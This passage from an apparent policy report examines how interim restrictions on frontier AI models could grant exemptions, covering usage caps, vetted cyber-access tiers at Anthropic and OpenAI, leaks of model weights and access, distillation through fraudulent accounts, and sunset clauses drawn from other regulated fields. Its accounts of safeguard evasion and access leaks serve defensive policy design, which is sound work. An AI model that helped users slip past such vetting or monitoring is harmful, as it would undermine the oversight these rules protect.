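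But small orders did not count towards the ceiling for each country. Steptoe's *The diffusion rule is retired but AI remains in geopolitical crosshairs* gives that ceiling as 50,000 H100s until 2027 for the middle group of countries, which included most US trading partners. BIS set it at 790,000,000 TPP in total for 2025 to 2027. Thirty buyers taking the full small order in a single year would together have exceeded that ceiling, as would ten buyers doing so every year until the end of 2027. The exception therefore lacked a limit on the total each country could receive through small orders, like the national total in the chemical convention.

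A yearly limit also lets a buyer accumulate chips. A buyer that took the full amount in 2025 and again in 2026 would have owned about 3,400 H100s, more than the 2,048 H800s, a chip with slower interconnect, that DeepSeek used to train V3. BIS could answer that it was worried about the most advanced models, which took far more chips to train. Even so, the limit was high for research. At roughly $30,000 a chip, 1,700 H100s cost about $50 million, more than almost any university would spend on them in a year.

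BIS applied the limit to each owner of the chips and did not mention in its explanation adding up the purchases of companies in the same group. This can matter when companies buy through subsidiaries. Under the later rules, Chinese firms such as Alibaba could buy restricted chips through their subsidiaries in most other countries because officials had not consistently traced purchases to the parent company, according to The Next Web's *Trump officials fear a loophole let Chinese firms buy Nvidia Blackwells*. A limit per holder should count everyone under the same control as one holder.

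The exception had little chance to work because the Trump administration gave up enforcing the rule two days before the compliance date of 15 May 2025. According to Holland & Knight, the November 2026 rule formally removed both the exception and the worldwide licence requirement that had made it necessary. But under the newer rule's controls on five countries, a Brazilian university without American connections apparently needs a licence for an order that the 2025 rule would have exempted.

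### Limits on the use of a model

A quantity limit works for hosted access to a model because the holder uses up requests, as with a chemical, and the host can count them. It does almost nothing to restrict someone who has the weights because, as with germs, one copy is enough to make any number.

Developers already limit how many requests a customer may send per minute or per day, mostly to share out capacity and control costs. OpenAI has given approved researchers up to $1,000 of credit that expires after twelve months. An exemption could use the same kinds of limit, but a limit per account is not enough. Anthropic reported in February 2026 that three Chinese laboratories had generated more than 16 million exchanges with its models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. The average was about 670 per account, fewer than many honest researchers would need.

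Suppose an interim exemption admits 200 projects with 5,000 requests each, or one million requests in total. If a tenth of the projects are dishonest, they obtain at most 100,000 requests. That many well-chosen requests might still be useful to a rival, since Anthropic attributed only about 150,000 of the 16 million exchanges to DeepSeek. This is a reason to start with a lower total, perhaps 300,000, and raise it as projects report what they have used. A cap does much less against a user who needs only one dangerous answer, such as working code to exploit a particular flaw.

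Limiting the number of requests no longer limits computing power well, because a single request for an agent to work on a long task may use more than thousands of questions with short replies. The allowance should therefore also limit tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes) and the number of agents running at once. Security testers may legitimately need large allowances, so a project should be able to get more by showing results from a smaller run.

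A fixed amount of compute also becomes more useful as methods improve. The AI Diffusion Rule addressed the opposite problem, that a fixed limit would fall further behind the frontier. It let approved data-centre companies install the equivalent of about 40,000 H100s per country in early 2025, rising to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these limits to stay about twelve months behind what it expected the most advanced models to require. A four-month restriction has little need for such a schedule, but anyone renewing it should recalculate the limit.

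A host can limit an exemption by task, allowing some kinds of request and blocking the rest. For example, it could let a project test its own software for flaws but not produce code that attacks other systems. Task limits match the risk more closely than other limits do, but they are the hardest to enforce because the model or a filter has to recognise the task from the request. The 2026 chip rule's exception for recommendation systems has a similar difficulty. A task limit is most reliable when the project can name a fixed target, such as one program or one test set, and the host blocks everything else.

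**Location.** American statistical agencies let approved researchers study confidential records about people and companies in secure research centres, where staff check the results before releasing them. An AI developer or a government testing body could do the same with model weights. Researchers who need to examine a model's internal workings would run their experiments on the host's servers and take away only their findings. This would be slower than working on their own machines. The host would also see their ideas before publication, so the access agreement should forbid the developer to use those ideas.

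A limit on where an item is located fails if people elsewhere can use it. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese AI startup gets access to 2,300 banned Blackwell GPUs* reports on a Wall Street Journal investigation into INF Tech, a Shanghai company that used Nvidia chips operated by an Indonesian firm in Jakarta. The chips never entered China. Under the AI Diffusion Rule, approved companies based in the United States or 18 allied countries could put at most 25% of their AI computing power outside that group and at most 7% in any one country outside it, and American companies had to keep at least half in the United States. These limits applied to the location of the hardware, and the rule placed no new limits on ordinary use of models over a network.

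Cloud companies issue temporary credentials that expire automatically. Amazon's last from fifteen minutes to 36 hours, depending on the type, so a stolen one soon becomes useless. A research exemption also needs an approval that lasts for weeks and ends on the date in the project's plan. For a four-month restriction, it would be reasonable to approve access for 30 days at a time and renew it on receipt of a short report. As under the European chemicals rule, the first approval could be quick and renewals could require evidence of progress. A warning a week before expiry would keep a late report from ruining a long experiment. If the exemption lets a researcher hold a copy of a model's weights, the end date can only oblige the researcher to delete it, and nobody can verify the deletion with confidence.

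The rules need to define who falls outside these limits. Defensive security is the part of an AI exemption most likely to develop the methyl bromide problem, because defenders have a strong claim to large amounts of access and applicants could describe many projects as defensive. If officials leave defenders uncapped, they should at least decide for themselves which projects count as defensive, and publish the category's total use each month beside the capped research total so that a sudden shift from one to the other is visible. A hospital or power company under attack could receive a small emergency allowance at once, with a review within a week.

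If the host allocates the total quantity allowed under an exemption in the order applications arrive, large laboratories with staff to write them will take most of it in the first days, and an independent researcher with a better question may find nothing left. Governments avoided this with methyl bromide by allocating tonnes to named uses for a year at a time. Over four months, it would be simpler to release the total in monthly portions and reserve part of each for applicants who have not yet received any.

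## Admitting and checking authorised users

Limits on each authorised user work only if someone decides who is authorised and keeps checking that nobody else has gained access. In AI, developers have done most of this through their trusted-access programmes, but on 26 June 2026 the US government itself chose the partners for Anthropic's Mythos 5 and the first customers for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol.

### Invitation, application and government approval

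Project Glasswing began as an invitation-only programme. In April 2026, Anthropic gave Mythos Preview to eleven partners, including Apple, Microsoft and JPMorganChase, and to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, according to its *Project Glasswing* (2026). The newsletter article *US to Evaluate Upcoming Models* reported that the White House opposed a plan to add another 70, citing national security and doubts about whether Anthropic had enough computing power to serve everyone. Anthropic still expanded the programme to about 200 organisations in June, adding some in sectors such as power, water and healthcare, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026).

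OpenAI instead took applications through its Trusted Access for Cyber programme, which it launched in February 2026. In April it added tiers that give users access to more powerful capabilities if they pass stricter identity checks. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) contrasted this with the roughly 40 organisations that then had access to Mythos Preview. OpenAI later reorganised the programme into two tiers, Daybreak Blue and Daybreak Red.

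Anthropic has since moved towards OpenAI's approach. On 6 October it expanded its Cyber Verification Program, which now takes applications for three tiers and includes its newest Mythos models. Glasswing members were grandfathered into the top tier and need no new approval for current models. Anthropic chose those members itself, but it now reviews every new applicant for that tier together with the US government.

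The table gives the terms in force at the end of November 2026 for OpenAI and in early December for Anthropic.

| Tier | Who may apply | What approval allows | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Defensive work such as analysing malware and responding to attacks | None by default | Two days |
| Anthropic, Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on systems to test them, and writing the tools for this | 75 | Two weeks, currently longer |
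| Anthropic, Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised testing of critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Blue | Organisations and individuals | Fewer refusals of defensive requests on some general models | None stated | None stated |
| OpenAI, Daybreak Red | Organisations | Fewer refusals on the newest general models, and access to specialised cyber models | None stated | None stated |

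A dishonest member could do much more in some tiers than in others. it-daily's *Access Restricted to Vetted Partners* reports a test using requests for offensive techniques, such as getting around a login. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 1.5% of them with its ordinary safeguards and about 2% in Daybreak Blue, while an older specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, answered 57.3%. On this measure, wrongly admitting someone to Blue adds little risk, so it makes sense to vet Blue applicants quickly and spend the reviewers' time on Red.

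Two White House offices, one for cybersecurity and one for science and technology, asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 Sol to partners the government had approved. According to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026), this was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before launch. The first users were about 20 customers, whom OpenAI did not name, according to AsiaOne's *OpenAI and Anthropic limit new AI models to Trump-approved customers* (2026). OpenAI complied but said it did not think such a process "should become the long-term default".

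The administration approved a broad launch within two weeks. OpenAI now offers GPT-5.6 Sol to any customer with standard safeguards, and members of both Daybreak tiers get fewer refusals. Officials published no criteria for choosing the first 20. Representative Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, complained that appointees were deciding "company by company" without a law or a process. Her complaint is hard to answer because companies that were left out could not find out what they lacked.

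### From application to removal

Suppose a water company's red team, staff who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, applies for Anthropic's middle tier.

Anthropic first considers whether a company is eligible for the programme. In October, Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* listed the main reasons for refusal: the applicant's business is outside defence, Anthropic cannot confirm who the applicant is, the applicant's government might be able to force it to hand over access, or the applicant mainly serves military, intelligence or police customers. The last two reasons concern an applicant's position rather than its conduct, so an honest firm can be refused and have no way to fix the problem.

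Next, the person applying shows a government photo ID and may have to take a live selfie. The company gives its legal name, address and registration number. Anthropic prefers evidence it can check independently, such as a public registry entry, and says a LinkedIn profile or a screenshot usually isn't enough. The water company must also show its listing in its sector's registry and prove that it has a working security programme, for example with a current security certificate.

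Then the company describes what it will do with the model. It names the team, its leader and its approximate size, and confirms that someone with authority over the systems will approve each test in advance. It must also show the team's competence with professional certificates, published work or a redacted report from a past test. These requirements are close to the standard the whaling court applied to design and conduct, except that Anthropic does not ask how much access the work needs.

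By accepting the terms, the company agrees to use the model only on its own systems. A security firm that wants to work for clients needs separate approval for each service, and clients may receive only finished results that the firm's staff have reviewed. All tiers forbid certain acts, including extortion and physical damage. The company also declares that it has protections such as background checks and phishing-resistant logins. Anthropic largely takes the company's word for this, although its systems can enforce some of the technical requirements.

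OpenAI asks individuals for more proof of account security than of skill. According to OpenAI, an individual applying for Daybreak Blue must be at least 18, have a paid plan, pass an identity check and sign in with a physical security key. Existing members had until 1 October to meet the new account-security requirements or lose access. For a company, OpenAI may instead review the whole organisation once. The company's administrators then decide which employees get access, so how strictly each person is checked depends on the employer.

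Monitoring starts once the team has access. Anthropic requires members to let it retain their data so that staff can review what its automatic filters flag. Some customers who are exempt from data retention keep that exemption in the programme, so Anthropic knows less about what they do. An interim restriction should not allow members to keep such exemptions. OpenAI adds a useful safeguard by requiring an administrator to enable Daybreak for a user or project after approval. In its coding app, the user must also switch it on for a request. Someone who steals an account and doesn't know this gets the ordinary model.

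Anthropic can narrow or withdraw access at any time if it sees activity that breaks its policies. An organisation that exceeds its user limit loses access in every workspace until it is back within the limit. A rejected applicant can reapply after seven days, but neither company's terms provide for an independent appeal. The lack of an appeal is ordinary for a commercial service, but harder to justify when a government restriction has made the programme the only lawful way to use a model.

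The full process is too slow for an emergency. A two-week review would have used up most of the eighteen-day June restriction. An order can avoid this delay by admitting, from the first hour, everyone the developer had already approved at a named tier, and letting officials remove particular members later. This carries over any mistakes the developer made in approving users, but it is better than shutting out every defender while officials write a list.

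### When access spread beyond the list

In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA language model to researchers who applied for them. Within about a week the weights were on a public file-sharing network. Approved users held full copies, so any one of them could publish the weights. Meta asked websites to remove the copies and went on accepting applications. In June, Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley wrote to Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, to complain that the restrictions were weak. In July, Meta released the next version, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

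In the RUSI paper *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) class the leak of Meta's model weights as accidental exposure. This is accurate for Meta, which had not meant to publish the model, but whoever posted the weights presumably did so deliberately. Meta later changed its policy, which made the vetting irrelevant.

In April 2026, Bloomberg reported that a handful of outsiders in a private online group had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *A group of users leaked Anthropic's AI model Mythos*). They got in because access controls were weak in the environment of one of Anthropic's contractors. Anthropic said it was investigating. The group reportedly hadn't used the model for attacks, but it still had access when the story appeared, about two weeks after the announcement.

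This second leak came through the developer's own supplier, not a Glasswing partner, so a shorter list of partners would not have prevented it. Drafters who require authorised users to pass background checks and use secure devices should require the same of the host's staff and contractors.

### Safeguards by type of access

Safeguards should match the type of access a user has, because the possible harm depends on it. Hurel and colleagues rate seven types of access as high, medium or low on each of eight risks, and list technical, procedural and contractual safeguards for most of the risks. The table combines these ratings and safeguards for the types of access that matter most here.

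| Type of access | Risks rated high | Main safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Asking questions and reading answers | Getting past the model's safety filters | Time-limited testing, agreed rules for reporting flaws |
| Reading the weights and other internals | Theft of the model, accidental exposure | Secure computing environments that allow no export, logged sessions, staff screening |
| Changing the internals | Tampering, removal of safety features, harmful use, access that continues after it should end | Isolated environments for modified models, vetting, automatic expiry of credentials |
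| Seeing the training data | Reconstruction of the model's abilities, accidental exposure | Need-to-know approval, separated data stores |
| Reaching the servers that run the model | Stolen credentials, access that continues after it should end | Physical security keys, least necessary privilege, a checklist when work ends |

The ratings, which the researchers call indicative, come from three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which has an interest in the rules for outside access, supported the project. The framework covers only independent evaluators of closed models, so it does not address a company that uses a model every day to defend its network. The first row is the relevant one for most defenders.

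The framework is most useful for showing that letting people question a model carries risks, as giving them its weights does. Hurel and colleagues rate theft through repeated questioning as a medium risk, and they find some risk in every type of access. The two risks they identify across access types, stolen credentials and access that continues after its purpose has ended, also apply well beyond AI.

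### Testing the checks themselves

Vetting that looks thorough on paper can still admit the wrong people. The best evidence comes from American controls on radioactive materials, which hospitals and industry use but which could also be used in a dirty bomb. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) and many states license the buyers. GAO, the congressional auditor, tested the system three times with covert investigators.

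| Year of report | What GAO attempted | What succeeded | What regulators did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2007 | Two licence applications | One. GAO withdrew the other after Maryland officials said they would visit | The NRC briefly suspended licensing and began to screen unknown applicants through meetings or site visits |
| 2016 | Three licence applications | One | The NRC reviewed its guidance on new applicants and trained licensing staff |
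| 2022 | Purchases from two sellers without a valid licence | Both | The NRC already had a rule in preparation to make sellers verify licences for these quantities |

Two of the five applications succeeded, but five is far too few to estimate how often the system fails, and the results can't show whether it improved between 2007 and 2016. Visits did help, since the prospect of one ended an application in 2007 and officials' questions during visits defeated two more in 2016. The 2022 test exposed a separate weakness, which is that careful licensing achieves little if the seller doesn't check with the regulator that the buyer's licence is real.

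In 2016 GAO had recommended that the NRC tighten the verification of licences for such quantities. The commission did not order work on the rule until December 2021, so the gap was still open when the investigators returned.

A host that runs its own model has less trouble with this because it can check every request against its member list. The weakness can return when members use the model through another company's cloud service. Anthropic makes such applicants link their cloud account and prove that they administer it. A drafter should require the same check for access through any reseller, and should commission tests like GAO's. In the first fortnight, a government testing body could submit several applications that ought to fail and several that ought to succeed. The valid applications matter as much as the invalid ones, because nobody otherwise counts the honest applicants who are rejected.

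### How long the list should be

David Lindner, the chief information security officer at Contrast Security, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that the Mythos leak "was bound to happen", since thousands of people at the admitted companies probably had access. The more organisations Anthropic added, he argued, the likelier a leak became. The size of this effect is easy to calculate if one assumes a rate. Let p be the chance that any one organisation leaks access in a given month, N the number of organisations and t the number of months. The chance of at least one leak is:

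1 − (1 − p)^(N × t)

With p at 0.1%, the results are:

| Organisations | One month | Four months | Six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 4% | 15% | 21% |
| 200 | 18% | 55% | 70% |

The rate is an illustration, because nobody has measured it. The formula also assumes that every organisation has the same rate and that a leak at one organisation or in one month doesn't change the chance of another. Real leaks are probably connected. If fifty members use the same contractor, one failure there could expose them all. For the same average rate, connected leaks make a month without any leak more likely, but a bad month much worse.

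The number of organisations is also a crude measure of exposure, since individuals leak access and companies differ hugely in how many people they give it to. If each user has a 0.001% chance of leaking in a month, forty large companies with 500 users each (20,000 in total) have an 18% chance of a leak each month. Two hundred organisations with 25 users each (5,000 in total) have only a 5% chance. On these assumptions, the longer list is safer, and a limit on users reduces the risk more than a limit on organisations.

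For hosted access, it also matters how quickly leaks are detected. With 200 organisations at the original rate, a leak occurs on average every five months. If outsiders keep access for two weeks each time, as they reportedly did with Mythos Preview, someone unauthorised has access about 10% of the time. Cutting the list to 40 organisations reduces that to 2%, but finding each leak within a day reduces it to under 1% without removing anyone. A leak of model weights is permanent, so the list of organisations that hold them should be as short as the work allows.

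One complaint about lists of authorised users is that they favour large firms. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) described selective access as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders can use the best tools. A security firm on the list can find flaws that its rivals can't, and may win their customers. When the government chooses, companies also have a reason to court officials. Neil Chilson of the Abundance Institute, a technology policy group, told Bloomberg Government in *Anthropic's AI Model Suspension Vexes Its Cyber, Tech Customers* (2026) that companies would end up "competing for political favors". Small organisations have fewer staff to make their case for access, although Lindner expects attacks that use AI to hurt smaller companies most.

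One argument for a short list of authorised users is that the host can watch them more closely. Another is that a few large companies maintain much of the software everyone else depends on, so fixing a flaw in Windows protects millions of organisations that never use the model. These were good reasons for starting Glasswing with companies such as Microsoft. They are much weaker reasons for keeping the list short for months, because the host can place limits on users and automate much of the monitoring, and small firms run many systems that the large ones do not maintain.

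The newer terms partly address the complaint. A small testing firm without formal accreditation can qualify for Anthropic's Red Team Access if it has been registered for a year, employs two certified testers and can show recent work. Anthropic has also set aside $35 million in credits for organisations that help volunteer maintainers secure open-source software (Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders*). Individuals have gained less, because they can apply only for each developer's lowest tier, and Daybreak Blue alone does not reduce refusals on OpenAI's newest models, including GPT-6.2 Astra.

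### Shutting out people who belong inside

A stricter check keeps out more dishonest applicants but also more honest ones. Suppose 1,000 people apply and ten are dishonest. A quick check that catches 80% of the dishonest applicants and wrongly refuses 10% of the honest ones admits two dishonest people and turns away 99 honest ones. A stricter check that catches 90% but wrongly refuses 30% admits one dishonest person and turns away 297 honest ones. Keeping out that one extra person means refusing 198 more defenders or researchers. This is worthwhile if approved applicants receive a copy of the weights, but probably not if they receive an account that the host can monitor and close.

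Camille Stewart Gloster, a former deputy national cyber director, told Bloomberg Government that the June order reduced the little time defenders had before attackers caught up. She warned that a blunt restriction could push people towards less transparent workarounds. According to Axios' *AI access fight divides Trump's tech allies* (2026), David Sacks, who had blamed Anthropic for the June dispute, warned publicly within weeks that restricting access to American models put the country's AI strategy at risk.

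Shutting out an evaluator does a different kind of harm, because officials are supposed to use its findings to judge whether the restriction is still necessary. Hurel and colleagues note that Britain's AI Security Institute assessed 30 models between 2023 and 2025. The institute lost access to Anthropic's newest models during the June order. In the autumn of 2026, the US government asked developers including Anthropic and OpenAI to withhold unreleased models from the institute, and Anthropic stopped British officials from reviewing Mythos 5.1.

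The Telegraph reported on 11 October that Washington had reversed the request. LBC's *White House reinstates UK access to new AI models for safety tests* attributes the change to lobbying by Kanishka Narayan, Britain's AI minister. Neither the White House nor the developers immediately confirmed it. LBC gives no reason for the original request. US officials may have worried about a foreign government learning of flaws before American companies could fix them, which would be a fair concern. An agreement on who hears of a flaw first, and how soon, would address that concern with fewer drawbacks than a ban.

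Admitting the institute would also add little risk of a leak. At the illustrative rate, one more organisation on a list of 200 raises the monthly chance of a leak by less than 0.1 percentage points. Officials would get a second opinion from people who have tested dozens of models. An order should therefore name the evaluators it admits, including allied governments' institutes, and require a written reason to remove one.

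## Deciding what happens at the expiry date

The evaluators given access under an order will produce much of the evidence officials need when the restriction reaches its end date. A restriction can end in four ways.

| Outcome | What follows the restriction | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse | Nothing | The US assault weapons ban in 2004 |
| Renewal | The same restriction with a new end date | The repeated extensions of the fentanyl class order |
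| Conversion | The same restriction with no end date | The HALT Fentanyl Act of 2025 |
| Replacement | A different rule | The 2017 review framework for virus research |

An order also needs a default, which is what happens if nobody acts by the expiry date. Under a sunset clause the restriction lapses, but a drafter can instead let it continue until someone decides.

It is usually better for a restriction to lapse by default, because an unplanned extra month would probably come after the capability lag has closed, when the restriction only burdens legitimate users. Officials also have less reason to decide on time if the restriction will continue anyway.

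Orders that stop a developer from publishing model weights need a different default because nobody can reverse the release. If such an order expires while officials are still debating it, the developer can publish the weights immediately. A single automatic extension of about 30 days would be a sensible default.

### Whether end dates produce real reviews

Jacob Gersen's *Temporary Legislation* (2007) treats a temporary law as a way of deciding in stages. Legislators know little about a new risk at first, and a temporary law makes them decide again with whatever they have learned since, whereas correcting an early mistake in a permanent law takes a new majority. Gersen favours a presumption for temporary laws when a risk is newly recognised. He also points out that a legislature has more control over an agency when it must keep renewing the law the agency runs.

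Sofia Ranchordás (2014) argues for temporary rules in *Constitutional Sunsets and Experimental Legislation*, mainly for fast-changing technologies. She says these rules need not create legal uncertainty, because lawmakers can announce the term and the evaluation in advance. She also favours experimental rules, which apply to only part of the population so that officials can compare that part with the rest.

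An agency could end a restriction on a hosted model by readmitting a random sample of customers a few weeks early. This would give a good estimate of common problems, such as how often a new filter blocks harmless work, but a poor estimate of rare misuse. If 3,000 customers return and none misuses the model, the true misuse rate could still be about one in 1,000, because the upper limit at 95% confidence is roughly three divided by the sample size.

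Gersen's and Ranchordás's arguments both depend on decision-makers using the information when the expiry date arrives. *Sunset Clauses and Counterterrorism Legislation* (Ip, 2013) examined whether legislatures had done so for anti-terrorism laws, many passed in a hurry after September 2001, and found that the reviews varied widely in depth.

The American experience with expiry dates was among the better ones. Sixteen surveillance provisions of the Patriot Act were due to expire at the end of 2005. Congress held many hearings, passed two short extensions, and in March 2006 made fourteen of the provisions permanent and gave the other two a new expiry date. It also ordered the Justice Department's inspector general to audit some of the FBI's demands for records, and in 2007 he reported serious misuse. The expiry date therefore led to new evidence, but most of it arrived after Congress had made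 the fourteen provisions permanent.

The British government's power to impose control orders, which could confine terrorism suspects to their homes for much of the day without a trial, lapsed each year unless Parliament renewed it. Members could accept or reject each renewal but not amend it, and they renewed the power every year until Parliament replaced the system in 2011. A yes-or-no vote can still go against a government, as one did in Canada in 2007. Opposition parties, which together held a majority, voted by 159 to 124 to let two powers lapse, one allowing police to arrest people to prevent an attack and the other allowing judges to compel testimony. The police had barely used either power, and Parliament restored both in 2013.

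Rebecca Kysar (2011), in *Lasting Legislation*, objects that every expiry date gives interest groups another reason to lobby and politicians another chance to extract concessions. In Texas, for example, most state agencies close on set dates unless the legislature renews them. In 2017 Lieutenant Governor Dan Patrick held up the bill that would have kept the state medical board open, forcing a special session on unrelated bills he wanted.

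This objection is strongest when what expires is valuable to many people and unrelated to the dispute, as a leading AI model is. The objection is a reason to let a testing body settle the factual question before any politician votes, but politicians can still bargain over the result.

### The pause on virus research from 2014 to 2017

Gain-of-function research changes a virus or other agent in ways that can make it more dangerous, for example to learn which natural mutations to watch for. On 17 October 2014, after accidents at federal laboratories, the US government stopped new funding for some of this work on influenza, SARS and MERS viruses. The pause applied if researchers could reasonably expect to make a virus more harmful, or more easily spread through the air, in mammals. It had no end date and was to last until the government had assessed the risks and adopted a policy.

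The head of a funding agency could grant an exception for research that was "urgently necessary to protect the public health or national security". The National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main funder, initially told researchers on 18 projects to stop. In December 2017 the New York Times put the total at 21 and reported that NIH had made exceptions for ten, five on influenza and five on MERS. The early exceptions included work to adapt the MERS virus to mice, so that scientists could test treatments on them.

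Nearly half the projects therefore resumed on a ground that sounds very narrow. Either NIH applied it generously, or the pause had covered work that was never very worrying. The counts can't show which, but the mouse studies suggest the second explanation for at least some projects. A more precise definition of the paused work would have spared the researchers on those projects the wait for an exception.

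The pause ended on 19 December 2017, after 38 months. NIH's standard research grants last at most five years, so a project without an exception could have lost most of its funded period. The Department of Health and Human Services, which includes NIH, replaced the pause with a framework that required a departmental panel to weigh the risks and benefits of the riskiest experiments before NIH funded them.

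Britschgi (2025), in *The Trump Administration Misses Key Deadlines for Imposing Restrictions on Gain-of-Function Research*, reports that the panel reviewed only a handful of experiments and let almost all go ahead unchanged. He adds that NIH kept funding gain-of-function work on SARS-like viruses in Wuhan during the pause, and that the panel never reviewed this work. NIH has maintained that the work fell outside its definition. The dispute partly reflects a weakness in the framework, which let NIH decide which of its own projects to send to the panel.

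### The pause that began in 2025

President Trump imposed a second pause on 5 May 2025. The White House's *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (2025), the text of Executive Order 14292, covers any infectious agent or toxin, while the earlier pause covered three kinds of virus. It lists seven outcomes, such as making an agent resistant to treatment or able to infect new hosts, and applies only if the work could have significant consequences for society. Agencies must tell the White House science office about any exception, but the order gives no grounds for granting one.

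The science office had 120 days to write a new policy, and the suspension was to last "at least until the completion" of that policy. The deadline passed on 2 September 2025 without a policy. The office did not answer Britschgi's request for an explanation. Bryce Nickels, a Rutgers geneticist who reviewed drafts for NIH until it let him go in August, saw no practical reason for the delay. He said the internal arguments were about how much the public would see and whether officials could bypass the process on national security grounds.

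Meanwhile, the pause reached some of the wrong projects. In July 2025 NIH suspended 40 projects, almost none of which involved viruses. They included work on bacteria and fungi that even critics of gain-of-function research thought posed little risk. Richard Ebright, a Rutgers molecular biologist and a leading critic of this research, accused NIH's virology staff of failing to report the dangerous projects they managed. He is a committed participant in the dispute, and his accusation concerns motives he couldn't observe. But a list with almost no virus research is strange for a policy that grew out of worries about pandemics. The Congressional Research Service's *Recent Executive Actions Related to Gain-of-Function Research and Laboratory Biosafety* noted that, until the final policy appeared, it was unclear whether older categories of restricted research would survive.

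The U.S. government's *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) came out on 20 July 2026, 321 days late. It prohibits federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. Research that might produce one of the listed outcomes needs a recommendation from a new independent review body, which should normally come within 90 days. Agencies can request a 30-day review if the expected benefits exceed the risks and the work responds to a declared emergency or is critical to national security. This is better than the 2014 exception because urgent projects still go through a review.

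The review body can also audit up to a quarter of researchers' declarations that their work isn't covered, which partly answers Ebright's complaint. It must publish a report every year, and the White House must review the policy at least every four years. ASM, the main American society of microbiologists, objected that the policy's broad categories would weaken the country's response to outbreaks, according to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*.

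The pause continued after the new policy came out because officials kept moving its end point. The executive order tied the end of the pause to the policy's "completion", but the words "at least" allowed a later date. An NIH notice of June 2025, quoted by the University of Maine, tied the end to the policy's "implementation". The policy keeps the suspension in force until agencies have issued their own guidance and the review body exists.

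NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), a notice of 28 July, gave agencies until 18 October (90 days) to set up the review body. For issuing guidance, one passage allowed 120 days, ending on 17 November, and another allowed 180, ending on 16 January 2027. On 24 November, Harvard Medical School's *Immediate*, a running list of regulatory changes, still showed the flagged research as paused and advised institutions to keep watching for guidance.

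Some projects will wait much longer. Universities have 180 days to set up internal review committees and must have their procedures in place before they can send a funding agency a proposal for this kind of research. If a university uses all 180 days and the review body then takes its full 90, the earliest decision comes in mid-April 2027, almost two years after the pause began.

| | First pause | Second pause |
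|---|---|---|
| Start | 17 October 2014 | 5 May 2025 |
| Projects stopped | 21 | 40 on NIH's July 2025 list |
| Ground for exceptions | Urgent need for public health or national security | None stated |
| Successor | A departmental review framework | A funding ban, with independent review of borderline work |
| Length | 38 months | More than 18 months, and still in force in late November 2026 |

Neither pause had a fixed end date. Both ended, or were supposed to end, when the government finished its own work. This design had a good reason, since a fixed date could have let risky research restart with no review in place. But every delay holds back the researchers and hardly affects the officials who cause it. A drafter can keep the safeguard and still set a final date, after which the paused projects return to whatever review applied before the pause. The July policy makes that harder because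 it also replaced the older reviews.

### Emergency permits for banned pesticides

An exemption can also continue past its end date, as happened with neonicotinoids, a group of insecticides that harm bees. In 2018 the EU banned the outdoor use of three of them. But under Article 53 of its pesticide regulation, a member country may authorise an unapproved product for up to 120 days if no other reasonable means can contain a danger to crops.

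Pesticide Action Network Europe counted 236 emergency authorisations for 14 banned substances between 2019 and 2022, about 112 of them for neonicotinoids. The campaign group opposes these pesticides, but its count is based on authorisations that governments had notified.

Each permit ended on time, and governments issued another for the next season. The 120-day limit did little to restrict use because farmers sow a crop such as sugar beet once a year, within a few weeks, and the insecticide is already on the seed. A four-month permit covered a full year's need. A time limit on an AI exemption has the same problem if the user needs the model for only one long job, and a limit on how much the model is used then matters more than the expiry date.

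The reviews did not stop the repeated authorisations either. In 2021 the European Food Safety Authority examined 17 of the authorisations for sugar beet, from 11 countries, and found all of them justified, because farmers had no adequate alternative or because pests might become resistant to the one they had. The campaign group had helped to bring a case against Belgium, which had granted six authorisations in late 2018. On 19 January 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled in that case that a country cannot use Article 53 to authorise seed treatments that the EU has expressly banned. Within days France dropped its plan to authorise them again that year.

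The two findings are compatible because the authority had asked whether farmers needed the product, while the court asked whether governments had the power to permit it. A drafter should settle the second question at the start by stating whether an exemption can override the restriction's central ban. It is also worth requiring each repeat applicant to show what it has done since the last permit to find an alternative, because farmers who were sure of another permit had little reason to look for alternatives.

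After leaving the EU, Britain kept issuing emergency authorisations, but farmers could use the product only if the forecast level of the virus that aphids carry to sugar beet was high enough. In 2021 the forecast was about 8%, just under the 9% threshold, so they could not use it. The government raised the threshold to 19% in 2022, 63% in 2023 and 65% in 2024, but the forecast was higher each year and farmers used the product. The government refused the application for 2025. The condition worked as intended in 2021 because officials had set the threshold and chosen the forecaster before anyone knew the forecast.

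### Electronics exemptions that continue while a request is pending

The EU also restricts hazardous substances such as lead and mercury in electrical equipment, with exemptions for uses where they are hard to replace. Under Article 5 of Directive 2011/65/EU, most exemptions last up to five years. A company that wants a renewal must apply at least 18 months before the exemption expires, and the European Commission should normally decide at least six months before expiry. If the decision is late, the exemption stays valid until it is made. If the Commission refuses, the exemption ends 12 to 18 months later.

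This protects companies from the Commission's delays, which is fair, because a manufacturer can't redesign a product overnight. It also lets applicants benefit from a slow decision. The exemption for mercury in common fluorescent tubes was due to end on 21 July 2016. Manufacturers applied in time, but the Commission did not decide until December 2021, and the exemption ended on 24 August 2023, more than seven years late. Several exemptions for lead in metals and solder passed their end dates in 2021 and remained valid until the Commission decided on them in late 2025.

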